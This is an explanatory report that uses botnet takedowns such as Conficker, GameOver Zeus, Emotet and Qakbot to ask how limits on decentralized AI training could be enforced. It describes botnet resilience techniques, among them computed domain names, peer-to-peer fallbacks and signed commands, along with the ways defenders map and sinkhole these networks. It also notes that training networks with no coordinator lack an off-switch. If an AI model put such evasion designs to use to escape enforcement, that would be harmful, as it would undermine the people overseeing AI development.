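# What botnet takedowns teach about enforcing limits on decentralized AI training

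## Botnets, takedowns and AI training on scattered computers

A botnet is a network of computers or other devices running software that lets one operator command them, usually without their owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal banking passwords, flood websites with traffic and hide the source of other attacks, and some states use them for espionage. For two decades, police forces, courts and technology companies have tried to shut down botnets whose machines were spread across homes, offices and rented server halls in many countries.

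AI training has begun to spread out in a similar way. Until recently, training a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, required thousands of specialized chips in one place. Newer methods let groups of strangers train a model together over ordinary internet connections. The open projects that do this today are lawful, and their participants join by choice. But lawmakers have started to attach duties to very large training runs, and some want the power to stop certain kinds of AI development altogether. Officials could enforce such a limit fairly easily at one large data center, but they would face a problem familiar to botnet investigators if the training ran on hundreds of machines in dozens of countries.

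### How a botnet works

A botnet operator, or someone the operator pays, infects a device by getting a small program onto it through an email attachment, a flaw the owner never patched, or the factory password on a home router or camera. The device is now a node, meaning one machine (or one small group of machines at a single site) that takes part in a network. The program contacts a command server, which the operator uses to send instructions to all the infected devices.

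The program usually finds that server by a domain name instead of a fixed numeric address, so the operator can move to a new server by changing a single record. Many operators also place relays between the nodes and the machine they work from, so an investigator who examines an infected laptop sees only the nearest relay, which may be another victim's computer.

This design is cheap and fast, but every infected device depends on a few servers and domain names, and whoever controls those controls the botnet. Some operators therefore build a peer-to-peer network, in which each infected device, or node, keeps a list of other nodes and forwards orders to them instead of relying on a central server. The operator signs the orders with a secret cryptographic key so that the nodes ignore anyone else's. Removing one server does not stop such a network. But nodes must share one another's addresses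 to stay connected, so a defender who runs a fake node can collect those addresses and gradually map the network.

Operators earn money from the nodes in several ways. They can sell residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through other people's home internet connections, so that a fraudster abroad looks to a bank like a local household. They can also run computations on the devices, typically to mine cryptocurrency. Of these uses, running computations is the closest to AI training.

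### How a takedown works

A takedown is a coordinated effort to cut an operator off from a botnet by seizing servers or domains, redirecting traffic, cleaning devices or making arrests. Investigators first have to find the botnet. They may take apart a captured copy of the malicious program or work from flow records kept by network operators. These records show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. A thousand home routers that all contact the same obscure address every few minutes stand out in such records even if nobody can read the messages.

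Police with a warrant can seize a command server or copy its disks at the hosting company, which often gives them customer lists and payment records as well as control of the botnet. A court can order a domain registry to hand over a domain name, and technology companies have won similar orders in civil suits. Defenders usually redirect a seized name to a sinkhole, a server they run, so that infected devices report there instead. The sinkhole sends no criminal commands and lets defenders count the devices. The count is rough because several devices in one household can share an address and one laptop can appear under many addresses in a month. The malicious program remains on the devices, and if the operator regains a channel to it, the botnet can resume operating.

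Investigators who control a botnet's command channel can clean infected computers remotely by instructing the malware to delete itself. They need legal authority to do this because it alters private computers, some of them in other countries. Cleanup also leaves the original flaw or weak password in place unless someone fixes it separately.

These measures don't stop the operator from remaining free. An arrest requires attribution, which means establishing which person, company or state runs the network, and a government willing to act. An operator may live in a safe haven, a country whose authorities will not act against them or hand them over. When an arrest isn't possible, governments usually turn to sanctions, which still require knowing who the operator is. A government freezes the operator's assets and forbids its own citizens and companies to do business with them.

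The owner of an infected router is a victim and has no reason to want the program back after a cleanup, but a contributor to an AI training network installed the software on purpose and could reinstall it in minutes.

### Why AI training normally needs one site

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Each chip calculates how the weights should change to fit its share of the text, and the chips must combine these changes before the next step. The Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* says they do this several times per second. Inside a data center, short, direct cables keep the delay small. Over longer distances, each additional connection adds delay, and light in a fiber-optic cable travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

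Limited bandwidth is the bigger obstacle on the open internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so each exchange of data between computers would take roughly eight days. Training took about 235,000 such exchanges, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years at that speed.

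Low-communication training loosens this constraint. Each node trains alone for many steps, then shares a small, compressed update. This update, called a pseudo-gradient, is the difference between the node's model before and after those steps. The best-known method allows up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality, which cuts traffic by up to a factor of 500. When the startup Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model over the internet in 2024, the nodes worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. This way of training wastes some computation, and the waste grows with the number of nodes. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, and that a network of 10,000 nodes might need six times the computation of a single site to reach the same result.

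### Distributed and decentralized training

Two different groups use these methods, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate names for their approaches. In distributed training, one developer trains a model across several sites that it owns or rents, mostly to get enough electricity. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts, and few places can supply that much to one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how developers could build smaller data centers near power plants with spare capacity and run them as a single cluster. OpenAI and Google have both trained models across more than one data center.

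In decentralized training, many independent contributors pool hardware over the internet to train one model. By mid-2025, two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models of around 10 billion weights this way, using chips on different continents. The term is not used consistently. The Transformer article and Epoch AI's piece on power both use "decentralized" for a single company linking its own sites.

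Distributed and decentralized training have little in common for enforcement. A company that trains across five sites still has a head office, power contracts and chip invoices. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that fears about policy were overstated because only around a dozen companies own data centers that can supply enough computing power for a leading model, even across several locations. That argument is convincing for distributed training but much weaker for decentralized training, in which no participant needs to own many chips. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips in December 2025 had the combined computing power of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest data centers each held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, under 2% of the total.

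How hard it would be to stop a decentralized training run depends largely on its coordinator, meaning whatever part of the network admits nodes, checks their work or combines their updates. The coordinator plays the same practical role as a botnet's command server, because the nodes cannot continue together without it. Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training more strictly, as training with no central coordinating entity, but report that no project had fully achieved this by July 2025. Several were aiming to. In a fully peer-to-peer design, nodes would verify one another's work and replace failed members without anyone's approval. The people who build such systems acknowledge that they have no clear answer to the lack of an off-switch.

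### The limits in force and the limits proposed

Lawmakers measure training runs in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the totals have 24 or more zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of computation or computing hardware above which a legal duty applies. Such thresholds cover the whole run, so scattering the chips does not reduce the total that counts, but only makes it harder for an outsider to observe.

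The European Union's AI Act has the lower of the two main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page, with the text as of 27 July, confirms that this presumption survived the 2026 amendments. The company or group behind such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can mean before training ends. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can also order a model's recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines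 for GPAI Models* (2025).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover models that a collaborative has different people or organizations develop and then places on the market. The legally responsible provider is usually the collaborative's coordinator (an organization, not a piece of software), but it may be the collaborative itself, and officials would decide case by case. The guidelines are not binding, and applying them depends on being able to find the provider. The duties also apply only to models placed on the EU market, so a group that kept its model out of Europe would have no duties under them.

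California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the law filled a gap left by the federal government. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. That person must publish a report on the model before or at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require permission to train, and the state's Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 has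 no clause on collaborations, though "initiated the training" seems to cover whoever launched a joint run. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only model developers, whereas an earlier, failed Californian bill would have covered compute providers too. Someone who lends or rents out chips for a decentralized run therefore has no duties under either law.

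President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give the government up to 30 days with new models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). It gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The administration seems to have become stricter since then. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

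That bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, is one of three serious proposals in Congress, alongside Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft comes closest to regulating training itself, since a federal office could enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and Senator John Kennedy has promoted a "kill switch" bill. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that, according to senators, neither of these was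 advancing, nor was Senator Josh Hawley's safety bill. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

No law in force in the European Union or the United States forbids decentralized training as such. The existing duties are to notify, assess, publish and report. The comparison with botnets therefore concerns a possible future in which a government caps or bans some training and a group continues anyway.

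Decentralized runs were still well below the legal thresholds when Epoch AI counted them in December 2025. The largest had used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, at least 16 times less than the European threshold and 160 times less than California's. But their size had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once gathered enough machines to perform 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is a different kind of workload, so the comparison gives only a rough magnitude. Epoch AI doubted that decentralized projects would match the largest companies this decade, but they could cross a fixed legal threshold long before then.

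### Four questions for every case

Operations against scattered networks differ in legal basis, target and budget, but we can compare them by asking how investigators found the network, how they identified its operator, what they disconnected, and whether the network stayed down.

Investigators can map every node in a botnet without learning who operates it. They can seize its servers, domain names or money, remove the program from each device, or arrest the operator, and their choice determines what the operator has to rebuild. Whether the network stayed down is hardest to establish, and requires counting active devices weeks and months later, because a botnet can stop operating on the day of a seizure and return on new servers after a few months.

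## Conficker and GameOver Zeus: botnets built to survive the loss of their servers

By 2008 security teams had become good at blocking the few dozen fixed domain names a typical botnet depended on, so botnet authors began to design around this. Conficker, which started spreading in November 2008, had its infected machines compute new domain names every day. GameOver Zeus, a bank-fraud botnet that appeared in September 2011, passed orders from one infected machine to the next and used computed domain names as a backup. Defenders disrupted both botnets, using quite different methods, but many machines in each stayed infected long afterwards.

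### Names computed from the date

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks before the worm appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version, released in late December 2008, also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. Estimates of the worm's peak size ran as high as 15 million machines. Others thought that too high, but nearly everyone put the peak above five million.

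Each infected machine ran a domain generation algorithm, a formula that produces a new list of random-looking domain names each day. All the machines computed the same 250 names. The operator could compute them too, and needed to register only one and put a server behind it. The machines worked through the list every three hours, and any machine that reached the server would download new instructions or a new version of the worm. To prevent this, defenders had to control all 250 names every day.

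Researchers took the program apart and recovered the formula fairly easily. They could then compute future lists and register the names before the operator did. This let them count the machines and keep them waiting for orders, but the researchers couldn't give orders because the machines accepted only code signed with the operator's secret key.

### Registering the names first

Security companies had tried this once before, against the spam botnet Srizbi in late 2008. FireEye registered Srizbi's computed names for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford to, and the operators then took the botnet back.

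The effort against Conficker began just as precariously. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives a chronology from inside ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. In January 2009 the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, largely at its own expense. On 28 January it asked ICANN for help with the fees. Within a week, staff from ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several registries met in Atlanta. A registry keeps the master list of names under a top-level domain, such as .com or .de. The three companies that ran the five top-level domains used by the first version of Conficker agreed to block the names themselves. ICANN waived its usual fees, which nobody had asked it to do before.

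This group of volunteers became the Conficker Working Group. According to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), its members pointed the names at six sinkholes, and some internet providers used data from these to find infected computers. Microsoft announced the group on 12 February and offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Conficker's author. By then, the group had already registered every name for the next ten days.

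The second version of the worm added three top-level domains, including China's .cn. Members of the group had worried that China would not cooperate, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly after a public holiday. They even took over some names that were already owned, without first checking who owned them. China kept its own sinkhole data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States later caused friction in the group.

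The computed domain names sometimes matched real websites. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines would have tried to contact it that day. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes. In a few other cases, the group wrongly shut down a legitimate site and restored it after the owner complained. The Rendon Group acknowledges that people might question private companies' authority to take down domains without regulatory oversight, but considers such takedowns essential to containing the botnet.

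### From 250 names to 50,000

The worm's author was evidently following all this. In late February and early March 2009, researchers identified a new version, which most called Conficker C and Microsoft called Conficker D. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains from 1 April. Most of the additional top-level domains belonged to individual countries, whose registries follow national rules. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of those registries.

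The working group had only a few weeks. It prepared a briefing for the registries, and ICANN's staff gave each country's registry a list of names to block. Some registries would not act without a court order. Piscitello points out that waiting even a day for a court order can hold up the response when a new list comes out every day. A few registries said national rules forbade what the group was asking, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Still, the vast majority cooperated.

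Conficker's author could raise the number of names by rewriting a few lines of code, but the defenders then had to recruit about a hundred more organizations, so Piscitello concluded that blocking names at the registries does not scale. The larger list also made each name less useful to the operator. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names on a given day, so a single registered name would have reached about 1% of the machines. With a million machines running the new version, that is still around 10,000, and they could have passed an update on to others through Conficker C's peer-to-peer channel, which let infected machines find one another and exchange files. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were mainly there to keep them busy.

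On 10 and 17 March, the defenders also left two domain names unregistered by mistake, and more machines upgraded to the new version. In all, nearly a million machines moved to Conficker C.

On 1 April the group blocked all the domain names, and nothing happened. A week later the operator used the peer-to-peer channel to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on machines infected with Conficker C. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus for $50 to $100. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people associated with the $72 million scheme.

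The domain blockade worked as planned, but the operator still reached the machines that had a second channel. The millions of machines running older versions had no second channel and stayed cut off. When the Rendon Group finished its history in mid-2010, the operator had made no further attempt to update any version. The blockade may have been the reason, but several researchers thought the publicity had scared the operator off. Much of the evidence for the Conficker Working Group's success comes from interviews with 15 of its own members, who also reviewed the draft of the history.

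Nobody had publicly identified the author by then, despite Microsoft's reward. The best-known clue was that the first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, which led some analysts to suspect that the author lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law.

### Six years of cleanup

The working group's members regarded not cleaning infected machines as their biggest failure. Asghari and colleagues measured the extent of this failure in 62 countries, using the Conficker sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014. In most botnets, the number of infected machines depends on both how many the operator adds and how many defenders clean. Conficker's operator had abandoned it, so a falling count mostly reflected cleanup.

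A weekly count of internet addresses would have made Germany look far more infected than it was, because a German household typically received a new address every 24 hours, whereas a Dutch household could keep the same one for months. The researchers instead used the average number of addresses per hour, which misses machines that are switched off but makes countries comparable. They also discarded sudden drops caused by sinkhole outages and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

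They then fitted a curve to each country's figures. The number of infected machines grows quickly at first, levels off as the worm runs out of vulnerable computers, and declines after a peak by a constant percentage each week:

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

Here H is the height of the peak, t_P is the week in which it occurred and γ is the rate of decline. The median value of γ was 0.009 per week, or a fall of 37% a year. At that rate, the number of infections halves in about a year and a half. Infections fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the sinkhole started.

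Several governments and industry groups had set up national campaigns to speed up the cleanup. Germany's identified infected customers, notified them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call center. Asghari and colleagues compared the countries that had such campaigns, including Germany, Australia, Japan and South Korea, with the rest. They found no visible effect on how fast the worm spread, how high it peaked or how quickly it declined. For the rate of decline, the p-value was 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

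The test included only a handful of countries with campaigns, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German center also said much of the country's response to Conficker came before the center opened. But participants in the German and Dutch campaigns confirmed they had sent Conficker data to internet providers, so the campaigns had not ignored the worm. The providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator wasn't worth contacting customers about. Two North American providers that did contact their customers said some ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected.

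Differences between countries had more to do with the state of their computers. National levels of technological development and software piracy together explained 78% of the variation in peak infection, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Users of pirated copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. In many countries Conficker infections fell even more slowly than use of the vulnerable versions, so owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than average to upgrade.

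Leaving the machines infected was risky even with Conficker's operator gone. When the researchers compared their Conficker logs with those of the GameOver Zeus sinkhole, 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses appeared in both. That figure may be too high because addresses are reassigned over time, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap.

### The layers of GameOver Zeus

Zeus was a family of programs that stole banking passwords. Its early versions relied on central servers, which researchers routinely tracked and attacked. GameOver Zeus was the peer-to-peer version, apparently designed to withstand those attacks. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues studied it and other peer-to-peer botnets in detail by taking the programs apart and testing attacks against the live networks, and published the results in 2013 as *SoK*.

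GameOver Zeus was built on a peer list. Each infected machine kept the addresses of some others and contacted them every 30 minutes to check that they were still there. It could ask one of these machines for more addresses and receive up to ten at a time. Orders, updates and new settings spread through these contacts.

Some infected machines served as relays, which collected stolen passwords from the others and forwarded them to the operator's storage servers. The operator changed the relays frequently and announced the new ones through the peer network. Seizing a storage server achieved little because the operator could direct the relays to another.

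The last layer was a fallback for machines that had received no update for seven days. Such a machine first tried a set of addresses written into the program. If none responded, it used Conficker's method. It computed a list of 1,000 domain names, which changed every week, and tried names from it at random until it could download a fresh peer list.

The operator also signed updates and settings, which the operators of earlier peer-to-peer botnets had not always done. In 2008 researchers showed that anybody could run programs on machines in the Storm botnet because it did not check who had sent an order. A defender could join the GameOver Zeus network but could not order the other machines to remove the malware.

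### Mapping a network from the inside

When a botnet has no central server to attack, defenders need an accurate map of its network, as Andriesse, Rossow and Bos point out in *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets*. The obvious way to make one is to crawl the network. A researcher starts with a few known machines, asks each for its peer list, contacts the machines on those lists, and continues until no new addresses appear. But most home computers are behind a router that blocks incoming connections, so a crawler cannot contact them and may miss them entirely.

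Rossow and colleagues compared crawling with a second method. They placed their own machine, called a sensor, in the network and waited for infected machines to contact it. A computer behind a home router can still make outgoing connections, so it will eventually contact a sensor that appears on enough peer lists. The researchers put sensors in seven botnets, waited three weeks for them to become well known, and then counted addresses over 24 hours in November 2012.

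In GameOver Zeus, the crawler found about 64,000 addresses, of which only 8,300 responded, while the sensor recorded 193,000. The difference was much larger in a botnet called Sality, where the crawler found 22,000 addresses and the sensor 912,000. Crawling alone would have underestimated Sality's size about fortyfold.

Counting addresses does not give an accurate count of machines. GameOver Zeus gave each machine a permanent identifier, which allowed a better count, and the sensor recorded about 140,000 identifiers in the same day. The population changed constantly, with up to 25,000 new infections a day, so any map of the botnet soon became inaccurate.

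### Overwriting the peer lists

To cut off the operator, defenders have to get the addresses of their own sinkholes onto the machines' peer lists, then push out the real peers, and then make sure that the machines cannot recover through a fallback. Rossow and colleagues built prototypes of this attack and tried them on live botnets. Their success depended on small details of each botnet's software.

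| Botnet | Entries a sinkhole could replace | Entries replaced at once | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Older ones | All | Domain names pointing to other infected machines |
| ZeroAccess (version 2) | Older ones | 16 per message | None |
| GameOver Zeus | Any | 10 per message | Fixed addresses, then 1,000 computed names a week |
| Sality | Only those with a poor reputation | 1 per address | None |

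When a machine infected with GameOver Zeus received a message from an identifier already on its peer list, it updated the address stored for that identifier. The researchers could exploit this by sending a message under a real peer's identifier, which made the machine replace that peer's address with a sinkhole's. This worked only on machines that accepted incoming connections. The rest received the sinkholes' addresses from their neighbors, and when they requested more peers from a sinkhole, it sent them false entries.

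The sinkholes had to follow the whole protocol or the infected machines would drop them. They also had to work slowly, because GameOver Zeus automatically blocked any address that sent too many requests. Unless defenders also disabled the fallback, the machines could download a new peer list from a computed domain a week later. The researchers concluded that to disrupt the botnet lastingly, defenders would have to attack the peer lists and get several domain registries to cooperate.

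Sality was even harder to disrupt. Each machine rated its neighbors by whether they answered correctly and shared only the addresses of those with good ratings. The researchers' sinkholes earned good ratings by acting like normal bots, but they could not remove established entries from the peer lists of machines behind home routers.

Defenders could instead try to break a network into isolated pieces by filling the peer lists with dead addresses. The researchers considered this a last resort because it is nearly impossible to reverse and leaves defenders without a log of infected machines to pass on to internet providers. They tested this attack only on single machines. Their sinkhole tests were prototypes and fell well short of a full takedown, but the researchers found at least one workable attack against every botnet they examined.

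### Operation Tovar and Evgeniy Bogachev

In 2014, police and security companies acting under court orders cut off the machines in GameOver Zeus from their operator in Operation Tovar. They had to deal with the peer lists and the computed domain names together, since either could have let the operator regain control. In 2015, Asghari and colleagues described the sinkholing as "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown.

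Their figures do show that defenders were still intercepting connections from much of the botnet months later. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, the sinkhole received contacts from almost 1.9 million addresses. The number of machines was probably much lower, but every contact came from a machine that was trying to connect to its botnet and reached the defenders instead.

American prosecutors indicted a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, as the administrator of GameOver Zeus, and the US government offered a reward for information leading to his arrest. He stayed in Russia, and neither measure brought him into American custody. The police had got further than with Conficker, whose author was still unknown, but the operators of both botnets remained free after losing infected machines.

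### Kelihos and the trouble with partial takedowns

The first version of the Kelihos spam botnet sent about four billion messages a day. Kelihos was also peer-to-peer, but its machines preferred the most recently seen peers and would accept an entirely new peer list in one message. Defenders sinkholed the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013) reports that a strikingly similar botnet replaced the second version in less than a day.

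Security companies disagreed about whether the old botnet had escaped. Rossow and colleagues count both operations as technically successful. They treat the replacement as a third version, which used practically the same protocol and could have been sinkholed in the same way. By their account, the defenders kept the machines they had captured and the operators built another network. The operators could do this because the sinkholes affected neither their code nor their ability to infect new computers.

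Defenders may also miss some of a botnet's domain names during a takedown. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to check for this. The method starts with the names listed in the takedown's court papers and uses historical records of internet lookups to find the servers those names had pointed to. It then searches for other names that had pointed to the same servers and keeps those that known malware had contacted or that had a bad reputation. Finally, it compares how often computers looked up each group of names. If the additional names received far more lookups than the seized ones, the takedown probably missed much of the botnet.

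By this measure, the first Kelihos takedown did well. Lookups of the seized names stopped, and the other names linked to malware received slightly less traffic than the seized ones had. But Kelihos malware collected before the operation contained a peer-to-peer backup, which the researchers think may have helped the botnet return.

A 2012 operation against the Nitol botnet did much worse. Microsoft took control of the name server for every address ending in 3322.org and redirected the names it had singled out as malicious to sinkholes. Other names linked to malware on the same servers received almost 14 times as much traffic as the redirected ones. The suspicious 3322.org names that Microsoft had not singled out also got a more reliable lookup service than before, at Microsoft's expense.

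These ratios are estimates, because a harmless website can share a server with a botnet and the researchers had no independent list of malicious names. They also tested malware from 45 botnets active in April 2013 by making its usual servers appear to be offline and watching what it did next. Two botnets computed new names and one switched to a peer-to-peer network. The other 42 lacked the kind of backup built into Conficker and GameOver Zeus. They had no backup or only a limited set of spare names and addresses, and the researchers judged that defenders could probably still disable them by seizing domains alone.

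The companies involved disagreed about whether takedowns were worthwhile. Brian Foster of the security firm Damballa wrote in a series of blog posts that they were haphazard, overlooked backup channels and did not lead to arrests. He told Dark Reading that companies could do takedowns right if they were more systematic. Richard Boscovich of Microsoft replied that counting the surviving botnets leaves out the computers that were cleaned and the working relationships each operation produced. Both men had a commercial interest, since Microsoft ran many of the takedowns and Damballa sold a rival approach to network security. A Damballa employee also co-wrote *Beheading Hydras*, and the company supplied most of the paper's data.

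Sources disagree about even the best-known success. In 2008 internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several botnets, and spam fell by about two-thirds. A FireEye scientist told Dark Reading that the botnets involved no longer sent any spam, while Nadji and colleagues report that overall spam returned to normal as botnets moved to other hosts. Both statements could be true, because a takedown can permanently stop particular botnets without reducing total spam for long.

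### What the defenders depended on

Conficker's operator depended on outside domain registries, and their staff could refuse to register any name the botnet computed. Such control works only if the people exercising it are reliable. According to Nadji and colleagues, the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a domain registrar to give back their domain names.

GameOver Zeus needed the domain registries only in an emergency, but its machines accepted as a peer any computer that used their protocol. The operator's signature protected the orders sent to those machines but not their peer lists. Rossow and colleagues trace the failure to vet new peers to the design of peer-to-peer botnets, which are built to do without the trusted central authority that secure checks would require.

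A decentralized AI training network would face a similar choice. If it admits anyone with a suitable chip, investigators can join too and record the addresses of the nodes they exchange data with. If it vets contributors, a court may be able to reach whoever does the vetting.

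## Emotet, Qakbot and Operation Endgame: from single takedowns to repeated campaigns

Defenders could isolate the machines in Conficker and GameOver Zeus but could not order them to delete the malware. In later operations against Emotet (2021) and Qakbot (2023), police took over the operators' channels and used them to disconnect or clean the infected computers. Emotet still came back ten months after its takedown. Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have attacked several kinds of malware at once in a campaign called Operation Endgame, and have gone after the operators again when they rebuilt.

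### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program that stole banking details, but its operators later began selling access to the computers it infected. Customers paid them to install other malware, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The operators of TrickBot and Ryuk benefited from this service, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Emotet arrived in emailed Word documents that looked like invoices, shipping notices or information about Covid-19. Once it had infected a few computers, it could spread across an organization's network.

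Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers around the world, some to manage the infected computers and others to spread the malware or serve customers. German and Dutch authorities led a two-year investigation with counterparts in the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Lithuania and Ukraine, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that police outside the United States first gained access to Emotet servers and found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020. Only about 45,000 of these were in the United States. The police then replaced the copy of Emotet on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers fetched updates from those servers automatically,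 so they downloaded the police file as an Emotet update. The file stopped the operators from communicating with the computers, which now contacted police servers instead.

The file did not remove anything that Emotet's customers had already installed, so a company with ransomware on its network was still in danger. Emotet itself also stayed on the computers until April 2021, when the module that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office had created uninstalled it, as Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) reported.

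Many of the servers that spread Emotet were hacked websites whose owners seemed unaware of the hack. The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies, and its staff abroad alerted authorities in more than 50 countries. The police took control of the botnet with help from eight countries, but cleaning up everything it had used required help from many more.

Emotet returned in November 2021. Dark Reading's *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary* reports that it now consisted of two botnets, with different encryption and additional commands. The operators also seemed to rely less on other criminals' services. The police had removed Emotet from the old machines, so its operators, like those of Kelihos, had to build another network.

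They could do so cheaply. The group had moved $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure in the same period, according to figures from Britain's National Crime Agency cited in Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021). Ukrainian police had identified two Ukrainian participants in the scheme, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021), but this did not prevent the comeback. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, had told the CyberScoop reporter Lyngaas at the time of the takedown that success often depends on arresting the main people and detaining them for longer.

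### TrickBot and Qakbot

TrickBot's operators recovered even faster. Microsoft and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, both tried to disrupt the botnet in 2020. Cyber Command announced its effort in October, according to Security Magazine. Dark Reading reported that the operators lost part of their infrastructure but began reviving the network within a few weeks. Police were still seizing TrickBot servers in May 2024.

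Like Emotet, Qakbot spread through spam and gave ransomware groups a way into their victims' networks. The operation against it in August 2023 also resembled the one against Emotet. The FBI gained access to Qakbot's infrastructure and identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It then redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which instructed the computers to download a program that uninstalled Qakbot. As with Emotet, the police left other malware in place and did not touch the owners' files.

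This time the police also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Between October 2021 and April 2023, the administrators had collected fees on about $58 million in ransoms. The announcement mentions no arrests. It came out while the removal was still under way, too early to tell how long the operators would be gone.

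### How three malware groups reacted

News coverage can show that a botnet has returned, but researchers need data from before and after a takedown to tell whether the operators changed how they worked. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) has such data for three malware families that police targeted, directly or indirectly, in late 2015.

The data came from 12 million customers of the antivirus company Symantec who had agreed to share records of what their computers downloaded. The researchers examined one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016, a total of 81.5 million downloads. Each record identified the file, the server it came from and the program that had requested it, so the researchers could trace malware back to the servers that delivered it and forward to anything else it installed. They checked the files three to four years later, when antivirus companies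 had had time to recognize more of them, and counted a file as malicious only if at least three antivirus products flagged it.

Dridex, which stole banking passwords, grew during its takedown. Police had arrested one of its operators by October 2015, and then ran a 60-day campaign to sinkhole its servers and clean infected computers. The number of servers delivering Dridex rose throughout that campaign and kept rising until about the end of February 2016. They were spread across up to 35 countries, and the operators used more servers in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain, the two countries leading the police effort.

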